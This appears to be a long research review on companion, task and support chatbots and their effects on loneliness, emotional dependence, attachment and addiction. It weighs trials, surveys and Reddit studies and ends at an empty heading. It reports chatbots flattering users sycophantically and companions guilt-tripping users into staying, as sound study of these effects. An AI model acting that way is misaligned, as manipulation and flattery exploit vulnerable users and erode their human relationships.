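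It is less clear that companions harm lonely people more than other people. Guingrich and Graziano divided their Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on loneliness, mental health conditions, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism. The more vulnerable group did not report a larger effect on their relationships. This is one of the few trial results on the question, but it is weak evidence because a comparison of 31 people with 47 would probably miss any difference smaller than about 0.65 standard deviations, and because people may misjudge how a chatbot has affected their relationships.

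Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a study that points to a lasting benefit. Severely lonely college students in China were less lonely after one, three and five months of using Replika, and they improved more than students who hadn't used it. People who start out very lonely have more room to improve than the average UBC student, so this result and the UBC result could both be right. But the Association for Psychological Science notes that it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and Dunn calls the question urgent because releasing such products is so appealing to technology companies.

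People who benefit more from a companion chatbot may also depend on it more. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 users in China recruited through online companion communities. The more people felt that the chatbot met their needs for closeness, freedom and competence, the higher they scored on problematic dependence (a standardised coefficient of 0.32). The researchers expected this link to be stronger among lonely users, who have fewer other ways to meet those needs. However, the link is partly due to overlap between the questions, because the dependence score includes feeling understood by the chatbot and relying on it for emotional stability.

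### People with anxious attachment

An attachment style is a person's usual way of relating to those close to them, which is different from being attached to a chatbot. People with an anxious style fear abandonment and need a lot of reassurance. A chatbot that answers at any hour, however often they ask, could suit them very well.

In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 frequent ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analysed 19,930 messages from those who shared usable chat histories. People with a more anxious attachment style were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT. For example, they found it easier to share personal struggles with it than with people. They also trusted it more and were more likely to follow its suggestions. Their messages contained more emotional words and more references to themselves.

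The paper also links anxious attachment to dependence, but its only question about dependence was whether people worried about relying on ChatGPT too heavily "for tasks". Anxious people tend to worry more in general, and relying on a chatbot for essays isn't emotional dependence. The study shows who relies on ChatGPT, but it can't show who is harmed by it, because it surveyed people only once and didn't measure loneliness or well-being.

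Wang and colleagues found that people who are uncomfortable with closeness trusted ChatGPT less and were less likely to say that it made them more capable, even though a chatbot makes no demands on them.

General anxiety differs from anxious attachment, but it seems to go with a similar kind of use. In a survey of young people in France, CNIL (2026), the French data protection authority, found that those with anxiety were more likely to regard AI as a therapist. Among those who used AI for personal matters, 70% of daily users saw it that way, compared with 31% of occasional users. This too is a single survey, and people may use AI daily because they see it as a therapist.

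### People with few human ties

Having few friends is different from feeling lonely, and the evidence on people with few friends is contradictory. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship on Character.AI was linked to better outcomes for people with few confidants than for others. A survey of older people found almost the opposite.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* covered 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, these users scored 1.2 points lower than comparable people who didn't use AI this way. The difference was 1.6 points among those with fairly few family and friends to rely on, and 0.7 among those with fairly many.

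Zhang and colleagues' survey compared people who used Character.AI for company with those who used it for other reasons, while the Guangzhou survey compared chatbot users with non-users. An older person who has managed to install a chatbot and enjoys talking to it may be livelier and more curious than a non-user with an equally small family. The Guangzhou researchers adjusted for health and digital circumstances, but questionnaires measure such differences only roughly.

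Among Guangzhou users who used the chatbot equally often, each additional point on the dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. By a rough calculation, a user about 1.6 points more dependent than average would be as lonely as a similar person who didn't use AI for company. So how people relied on the chatbot seems to have mattered at least as much as whether they used it, though lonelier people may also become more dependent.

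Other evidence on older people is encouraging but no more conclusive. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and their loneliness declined. But people often join such programmes when they are loneliest, and some would have improved anyway. The UBC researchers suggest that companions could be more valuable to isolated older people than to students, who are surrounded by potential friends. A trial like theirs in older people, with regular phone calls from a volunteer as the human alternative, would provide better evidence than any of these surveys.

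### Teenagers

The experiments described so far recruited adults and university students, so they provide little evidence about younger teenagers. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied what teenagers appear to write about companions on Reddit. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities, then used software to search for signs of attachment, distress and overuse, and a language model to identify posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The final dataset contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

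The quotations describe companions as a source of comfort and recognition, and as a place to explore identity and rehearse relationships. They also describe emotional dependence, chatbots taking the place of people, and trouble at school. Some users reported unwanted romantic or sexual turns in role-play. Many of the difficulties came from problems with the platforms, such as outages, changes to a character or the loss of its memory.

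These users felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. Reminding teenagers that they are talking to a machine may not protect them from these feelings, because many already know it.

The study can't show how common these problems are among teenagers. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, and instructed the model to prioritize passages about dependence, distress and difficulty stopping. Teenagers who enjoy role-play in moderation have little reason to write such posts.

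Nobody verified the users' ages either. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, and it found 74% of the teenage posts. But the model relied on clues such as mentions of parents, teachers and exams, so it would be more likely to miss a teenager who wrote only about the chatbot. That could exclude some of the most absorbed users, whose posts no longer mention school or family.

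## How do the effects of companion, task and support dialogue differ?

A user might tell a chatbot, "You're the only one I can talk to." In companion dialogue, the chatbot might reply, "I'm so glad you're here. I was wondering how today went. Tell me everything, I've got all night." In task dialogue, it might reply, "I'm happy to help. Is there a particular problem you'd like advice on?" In support dialogue, it might reply, "That sounds lonely, and I'm glad you told me. Who did you use to talk to? We could work out what you'd say to them now."

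| | Companion dialogue | Task dialogue | Support dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | A relationship the user enjoys | An answer or a finished piece of work | Help with a difficulty |
| Natural end point | None | The user has what they asked for | The user can manage without the chatbot |
| Other people | Part of the user's news, or sometimes rivals | Mostly absent | People to turn to |
| Measure of success | The user enjoys it and comes back | The result is correct and useful | The user's life outside the chat improves |

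One model could write all three replies under different instructions, and none of them is unkind. A good human friend would probably say something close to the third, and a company could build a companion chatbot that does the same. The table describes what each kind of dialogue is for, but a particular chatbot may do better or worse than is typical of its kind.

Experiments only partly support reading the table as a ranking of risk, with companions as dangerous, assistants as harmless and support as helpful.

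### Personal and impersonal conversations with ChatGPT

None of the trials described here randomly assigned people to all three kinds of dialogue. The closest is a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. One group received a personal topic each day, another received a non-personal topic, and the third could talk about anything. The researchers also divided each group by mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice), which made nine groups of roughly 110 people.

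The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the paper's October 2025 revision, neither the type of conversation nor the mode had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

The first version, from March 2025, reported more differences, and the press covered it widely. According to a summary by MIT Media Lab, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but with less emotional dependence and problematic use at moderate levels of use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users, but the revised version doesn't uphold this finding. It would have contradicted the usual ranking of risk, in which personal conversations are more likely to make people dependent.

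The link between heavier use and worse outcomes appears in both versions, but the researchers randomised only the type and mode of conversation. Participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, and lonely people may have had more to say. Fortune's (2025) report that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier" may therefore have cause and effect reversed.

The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that leaves someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. Cathy Mengying Fang says in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* that the team is wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

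Even heavy users in this trial spent little time chatting by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

The trial found no effect of conversation type, but this is weak evidence that the type makes no difference. With about 327 people per type, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for initial scores. It varied what people talked about, but the chatbot was always ChatGPT and never played a friend or partner. About 71% of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

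### Whom people would turn to next

In the same trial, conversation type did affect whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*). Participants answered this question before and after the month, and could pick both a chatbot and a human.

| Type of conversation | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
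| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations made people more willing to confide in AI and less inclined to choose a human, while a month of impersonal ones changed little. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared personal with political topics. Preference for AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group, which is the closest to everyday use, as in the personal group. Yet only about 10% of the open-ended group's conversations were for emotional support, compared with 43% of the personal group's.

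Before the first conversation, 31.6% of the personal group would already have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce a gap this wide well under 1% of the time.

The way Shi and colleagues selected their final sample may explain this. They analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, leaving out those who withdrew, missed surveys or daily tasks, or hardly used the chatbot. People who disliked confiding in ChatGPT would have been more likely to drop out of the personal group than the non-personal one, so those who remained in the personal group would have been keener on AI. The researchers adjusted for participants' first answers, but those who stayed may also have been easier to win over.

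These are stated preferences, and the researchers didn't track whom people actually turned to. Even in the personal group, far more people would choose a human than AI. Someone who adds a chatbot to those they would talk to hasn't become dependent on it.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether 13 behaviours in the conversations predicted a later preference for AI. Twelve did, including the chatbot validating the user's feelings and the user sharing problems. The researchers didn't randomise these behaviours, though, so the behaviours may not have caused the preference. Users who are already inclined to confide in a chatbot give it more feelings to validate.

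### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who use AI mainly for work benefit socially from giving it up. A benefit would suggest that the risk to people's social lives doesn't come only from companion chatbots. Of the 625 American ChatGPT users in the study, 84.4% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

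The researchers randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The control group gave up AI for a day because the team hoped this would reduce dropout and the temptation to give the expected answers.

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the control group, in standard deviations.

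| Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Number of people they interacted with, reported daily | +0.15 |
| Time spent socialising, reported daily | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Time spent working, reported daily | −0.05 (not significant) |

Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by a small amount, 0.10 standard deviations, so the average person who gave it up was less lonely than about 54% of the control group. The published p-value implies a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or general well-being. The average difference between the groups in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but it grew significantly over the two weeks.

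Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small exchanges with other people. When participants described how their social lives had changed, about 8% said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI, such as a recipe from a relative. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 42% noticed little or no change.

The translator who checks idioms with an assistant sixty times a day is an example of how this could happen. Before she had the assistant, she might have called a colleague about a tricky phrase and stayed on the line to hear about his daughter's wedding. She could lose these calls without becoming attached to or dependent on a chatbot, and a safety test for emotional reliance would detect no signs of it in her chat log.

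The result therefore makes it hard to separate safe task use from risky companion use. Time spent also has limits as a warning sign, because the effect on loneliness was no larger for people who used AI for longer each day. It was larger, however, for those who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, though early users may also differ from later ones in other ways.

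The trial doesn't show that task use caused the loneliness, because participants gave up every use of AI at once. About four fifths had used it for social purposes at some point, and occasional conversations about personal matters such as a breakup may matter more than their 3.2% share suggests. Some of the benefit may also have come from spending less time at a screen.

Participants also knew which group they were in. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while the control group got $5.71. The group that gave up AI was also more likely to finish the study (86% against 74%), although the results were similar when the researchers corrected for this. To take part, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some who felt they couldn't do without it.

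Two weeks after the trial, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They said they were using AI less, but usage data from those who shared it showed no significant difference between the groups. If AI use itself keeps people lonelier, the benefit should have faded once they went back to it. They may have kept up the contacts they had revived. They also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, so they may instead have been pleased to have managed two weeks without AI and answered more positively in general.

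These findings don't show that an assistant is as risky as a companion, because the trial had no companion group. The French trial of daily personal conversations also can't show whether such conversations displace more human contact than practical ones do.

### An app designed for support

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Flourish, the wellness app from the farewell audit, to test support dialogue. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to either six weeks of access to the app or a waiting list. They asked the students with access to use the app at least twice a week.

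The app asks users how they are feeling. Its chatbot, Sunnie, then discusses the feeling with them and suggests an activity, such as taking a walk in nature or complimenting someone. The designers wanted it to encourage connections with other people as well as with AI.

By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than those without it. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster with the app. Belonging and resilience improved, while mindfulness and a broad measure of well-being held steady with the app and declined without it. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work.

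The evidence for each benefit is fairly weak. Six outcomes improved relative to the control group, each with a p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the app did nothing) between 2% and 5%. The results all point in the same direction, but they come from the same students answering related questions, so they aren't independent evidence.

A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat. The researchers told the students with the app that it was "science-based", which may have influenced their answers. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that general engagement could explain some of the effect. A group that received the same suggestions on paper would have shown whether Sunnie added anything, because complimenting someone may help regardless of where the suggestion comes from.

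Three of the six researchers have ties to the product. Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and Julian De Freitas advises it and owns shares. De Freitas also led the farewell audit, in which Flourish was the only app with a clean record. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, declare no conflicts. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis, but they can't check how much students used the app because students reported their own use.

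Flourish also shares some features with companion apps. Much like Grok's companions, it rewards users with badges, counts their streaks and can send daily reminders. A reminder to go for a walk with a friend has a different purpose from a reminder to visit an AI girlfriend, but both bring people back to the app. The trial didn't measure emotional dependence, so it can't show whether support dialogue avoids it. The students did keep using the app, on about as many days in the last two weeks as in the first two.

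### A stranger or a chatbot

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments comparing emotional support from a chatbot with support from a human listener. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with AI or with another participant. About two thirds chose AI, mainly because they thought it would judge them less. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice.

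People who chose AI and got it were the most satisfied, scoring about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who wanted AI but got a human. Those who wanted a human but got AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but they didn't find the conversation significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. A model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the user had chosen AI, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them.

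The researchers couldn't randomise what people wanted, so this doesn't show that choosing AI makes its support work better. People who choose AI may just like talking to it more. The human listeners were also a weak comparison, because they were strangers who wrote about 15 words per turn, while the AI wrote 57. A friend who remembers a similar problem from last year might have done much better.

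Afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to AI said they would choose it next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again, whatever their initial preference. But the group sizes in the paper show that most of this gap arose because fewer people chose AI after talking to a human. The share choosing AI fell from 62% to 46% in that group and rose only from 68% to 70% in the group that had talked to AI.

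On these figures, five minutes with a stranger increased people's preference for humans much more than five minutes with AI increased their preference for AI. People who talked to a human also found the listener much less judgmental than they had expected, so fear of being judged may keep people from conversations that would go well. The comparison is rough, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger". But it suggests that someone who gets used to confiding in a chatbot might miss the experiences that would have changed their mind about people.

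### Support that always agrees

A chatbot can make people feel more supported without giving advice they rate as better. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, found that people look to close friends and family more than to AI for understanding and validation, but rate the two about equally for practical advice. Yet people who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o felt more understood and validated than those who used a neutral version, and rated its practical advice no better.

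In the longest of their five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose questionable decisions because constant agreement could do the most harm there.

People with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. But both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. People with the sycophantic version also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

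In the deactivation trial, people without AI had more human contact. In this study, the amount of contact stayed the same, but people enjoyed it less. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A chatbot could have this effect without ever criticising a user's friends or asking the user to stay.

A separate study of 592 people offers some support for this. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26). That could be good for someone with a minor worry, but someone about to end a friendship might not talk to a relative who would advise against it.

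The drop in satisfaction is a tentative finding, because the team had registered it in advance only as an exploratory measure. People rated their satisfaction during the three weeks, but the group with no chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the study can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The neutral chatbot's replies also went through a second step that removed any validating language. An ordinary assistant falls between the two, so switching from it to a sycophantic one would probably have a smaller effect.

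The sycophantic version left people less content with their friends, but measures of how they felt in the moment would have missed this, because people felt better after talking to it than after talking to the others. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who chose it were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that judged support dialogue by what users like would therefore end up building the sycophantic version.

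### Measured and assumed differences

Two of the differences in the opening table, the aim and the measure of success, are true by definition. Chu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with Replika and found a difference in the treatment of other people, but the two products also have different models and users, so the type of dialogue may not be the cause.

None of these studies tested whether people stop using a support chatbot once they feel better, so the idea that support dialogue has a natural end point is mostly an assumption. The Flourish students kept using the app. Support dialogue can also turn into another kind of dialogue, since Lu and colleagues found that therapy-like conversations move models away from their assistant character, while coding conversations do not.

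The best-supported difference in effects on users is between personal and impersonal topics, because personal conversations made people more willing to confide in AI again. The evidence that task use doesn't harm social life is weak, and the deactivation trial is some evidence that it does. Support dialogue may well cause less dependence than companion dialogue, but the studies here didn't test this. A test would need one model with three sets of instructions, a group without AI, and several months. At the end, the researchers could ask the AI users to stop for a week and record who managed to.

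## Is the bond a form of attachment or addiction?

The evidence that users become attached to companion chatbots is stronger than the evidence that they become addicted, though someone who is miserable without a chatbot may be attached, addicted, both or neither. Some users seek closeness and comfort from a companion and grieve when they lose it. It is unclear whether the bond also gives them confidence in the rest of their lives, as a good bond with a parent or partner can. Some users say they have lost control of their use, but researchers have not yet shown that companion chatbots cause a distinct behavioural addiction.

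### Four markers of attachment

Attachment theory first described the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. They identify an attachment by four markers. People try to stay close to the other party (proximity maintenance), and a long absence or loss upsets them (separation distress). They turn to the other party for comfort when something goes wrong (safe haven). The bond also makes them feel secure enough to explore and act independently (secure base), as when a toddler plays more boldly because a parent is in the room.

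In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that companion users show all four markers. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that people, pets and possessions each have only in part. A dog is there every evening but can't discuss a bad day at work, and a friend who can discuss it may be asleep or think the user was in the wrong. A companion replies at any hour and nearly always takes the user's side.

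The evidence that users seek closeness comes mostly from what they say. De Freitas cites interviews in which 14 Replika users described talking to the app daily, such as over lunch or before bed. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 101 Replika users from Reddit about eight relationships. They felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. They also felt about as close to apps and brands as to their colleagues, so they may have been unusually withdrawn. In a similar survey, users of ChatGPT ranked it below every human relationship. Usage logs record what users do, but not whether they do it out of habit or a wish for closeness.

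Separation distress has the most behavioural evidence. People have publicly protested updates and shutdowns, and have tried to rebuild lost companions elsewhere. Donated chat logs also provide some evidence that people use companions as a safe haven, turning to them for comfort. In experiments, a short chat made people feel less lonely, though loneliness was self-reported. But finding comfort in a chatbot isn't enough for attachment, because an attached person wants a particular one.

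De Freitas considers the secure base the weakest of the four. He cites a survey in which 18% of American teenagers had used companions to practise social interactions. He also cites the stronger sense of belonging in the Flourish trial, but the app's suggestions of activities with other people could have produced that without any bond. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 612 users in China. Those who were more attached to their companions were less lonely and had a clearer sense of who they were, and both were associated with a more active social life offline. But they answered only once, and people with settled lives may form bonds of every kind more easily. In the French trial, by contrast, people who confided in AI ate more dinners alone.

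Researchers could test this directly by asking companion users to do something daunting, such as joining a club, and seeing whether more of them try it when they can talk to their companion first.

Compan­ion chatbots provoke unusually strong attachment compared with other products. De Freitas and Castelo's team asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated their expected mourning at 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. They didn't expect to be more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing a favourite app or car, which suggests that their mourning ratings reflected more than annoyance. They still expected to mourn a pet more than Replika, even though the researchers had recruited them through Replika's own online communities.

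### Caring for the chatbot

Attachment concerns seeking care, but people also feel an urge to give care when someone seems distressed. De Freitas argues that companion chatbots exploit this urge too. If a chatbot says it will be lonely, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. De Freitas suspects that adolescents and older people who have lost relatives or pets are particularly susceptible. He also suggests that companions may displace people partly because users give chatbots the care they would otherwise give to family and friends.

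This would explain the student who began reassuring his companion that he wouldn't leave it, and the user who felt guilty for not visiting a chatbot partner more often. Guilt explained none of the extra time people spent with Jessie in the farewell experiment, but De Freitas predicts that such pleas work better on people who are already attached. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to have either one conversation or several weeks of personal conversations with a chatbot before it begs them to stay.

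### The case against both labels

The psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots. According to Dolan, they wanted to examine what researchers had measured before accepting the labels "attachment" and "addiction". They concluded that people form personally meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction.

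Users can seem attached to a chatbot when they attribute feelings to it, sense that somebody is there, or enjoy its company, but none of these requires a bond with all four markers. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. Those figures show that the students valued Replika, but someone can feel supported by a helpline without being attached to it.

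The disagreement with De Freitas is partly about how much evidence is enough. He takes the evidence for each of the four markers of attachment from different studies of different people, and cites no study that found all four in the same users. Some users are clearly attached if attachment requires only seeking closeness and comfort and suffering at separation, but nobody has yet shown that the bond also serves as a secure base, which a stricter definition would require.

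The review has weaknesses too. The records of the original search were lost, so the team had to reconstruct its set of studies, which it describes as non-exhaustive. The review also covered only work from 2025 or earlier. The lack of proof in 12 studies is a good reason to use the terms carefully, but it isn't evidence that the bonds are shallow.

### When companies take the chatbot away

When a company changes or closes a chatbot, researchers can study how users react to an actual loss rather than an imagined one. This is a natural experiment because researchers don't control the event, and it affects many people whether or not they wanted it.

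In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors. Replika then removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had flirted back replied "let's change the subject". Even users of the free version, which didn't include erotic role-play, complained that their Replikas' personalities had changed. Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

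De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit from January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The mood stayed worse for nearly a month, almost to the end of the data. The share of negative posts did not rise during the same period in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023.

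A later version of the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers 54,861 posts and adds OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. The Replika increase is uncertain because the daily counts in the 2024 version imply a rise from about 25% to 38%. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% in the Replika communities and 15% in the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

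Some of this must have been the anger of paying customers. The arrival of GPT-5 is a better comparison here than the June 2023 update, because it also took away something people loved, which the update did not. The milder reaction to GPT-5 suggests that Replika users had closer bonds, but OpenAI had advertised the new model in advance, and the two products attract different people.

Smith and colleagues describe a survey of Replika users soon after the change. The more users felt that their companion had become someone else, the more they mourned and the worse their mental health was. This fits the attachment account, though users who were already low may have been more sensitive to a change in tone.

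OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the dispute over the first removal. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

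In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, made up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. A post could count towards two reasons. Posting peaked around the final retirement despite two weeks' notice, though a campaign was already established by then.

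These are percentages of posts, and a few people wrote many of them. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, very few compared with the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Lai also points out that people write such posts for an audience, which may lead them to exaggerate their grief.

The closure of the companion app Soulmate was more final because the whole service disappeared. Lai summarises a study by Jaime Banks (2024), who found that users understood the closure as a deletion, a departure or a death. Their reactions depended on what they thought the companion was. Some saw it as a persona that could move and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in the app grieved its death as irreversible.

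### Ordinary grief or illness?

Grief doesn't show that a bond was unhealthy. Most people would expect someone to grieve for a dog they had walked every day for ten years. The bus driver who was low for a week after an update had lost something he enjoyed, and his life was otherwise going well. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* similarly argues that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly withdraws support from users of a mental health app, and that it can be a matter of consumer protection.

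To identify an illness, researchers would need to know how long the distress lasted and whether people could still work, sleep and look after themselves. The Reddit studies followed communities rather than individuals, so a month of unhappy posts could come from people who stayed unhappy all month or from different people who each felt bad for a few days.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of how users come to depend on companion chatbots and how they react when a companion is changed or lost. Reports of depression, insomnia and withdrawal came largely from users' own descriptions, not clinical diagnoses. The review also describes disenfranchised grief, or grief that other people don't recognise as legitimate. Someone whose companion has vanished may get no sympathy and may be too embarrassed to ask for it,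 which could make an ordinary loss harder to bear. But some users spent more time with other people after their companion was changed or lost.

A company can also make a healthy bond worse. People tend to become anxious and demanding when someone they depend on is warm one day and cold the next, and De Freitas suggests that abrupt updates to a chatbot may have the same effect. A user might then check on a companion constantly because it has become unreliable.

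### Testing the criteria for addiction

Definitions of behavioural addiction vary, but they usually include loss of control, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and continued use despite harm. The table applies these criteria to companion chatbots.

| Criterion | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Some users describe failed attempts to quit, and five of seven people who broke up with a companion went back | Most people who had to use Replika for a trial stopped soon afterwards |
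| Withdrawal | Distress after outages, updates and shutdowns | Grief can look the same |
| Tolerance | Very little | It is unknown whether users need ever longer chats for the same comfort |
| Continued use despite harm | Some users describe skipping classes or avoiding responsibilities to keep chatting | Mostly users' own accounts, without an independent measure of harm |

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for addiction. The three types are escapist role-play, treating the chatbot as a friend or partner, and endless questions and answers. Neuroscience News reports that the researchers compared hundreds of users' experiences with the standard signs of behavioural addiction and found damaged relationships, trouble at work and failed attempts to quit. These accounts make it hard to dismiss addiction as a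 figure of speech, but they can't show how many users are addicted, or whether a clinician who interviewed the same people would call them addicted.

Loss of control would be the easiest criterion for addiction to observe in behaviour, but most of the evidence is self-reported because chat transcripts rarely capture attempts to quit. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study that measured problematic use with a questionnaire whose items included trying and failing to cut back. App companies could check such answers against records of deletions, reinstallations and late-night sessions.

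The GPT-4o dispute is better evidence about withdrawal than an outage is. During an outage, users can't reach the chatbot at all, so missing one particular companion looks the same as craving any conversation. When GPT-4o disappeared, people could still talk to GPT-5 or a rival for as long as they liked, which should have helped if they craved only conversation with a chatbot. Yet only about 2% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, and in 28% of those that gave a reason, users wrote that nothing else was equivalent. This fits attachment, which typically involves wanting one irreplaceable partner.

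The argument isn't conclusive, because GPT-5 was reportedly colder, and people addicted to a chatbot's warmth might also complain about getting less of it. Someone can also be attached to a particular companion and unable to control how much they use it. To separate attachment from addiction, researchers could offer users who have lost a companion a new one that is equally warm and see whether their distress subsides.

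There is hardly any evidence of tolerance. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked warm chatbots slightly less as the month went on, but the fixed schedule prevented anyone from chatting more to compensate. Among heavy ChatGPT users, the share of emotional conversations mostly stayed level or fell over time. This doesn't test tolerance directly either, because a person can spend more hours on emotional conversations even as those conversations become a smaller share of their total use.

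Questionnaires can't settle whether the bond is attachment or addiction, because many are based on the assumption that it is addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers have often adapted measures of "AI dependence" from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction. Some people will report symptoms of addiction if researchers ask about them, but that doesn't show that the symptoms form a distinct disorder.

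### What the label changes

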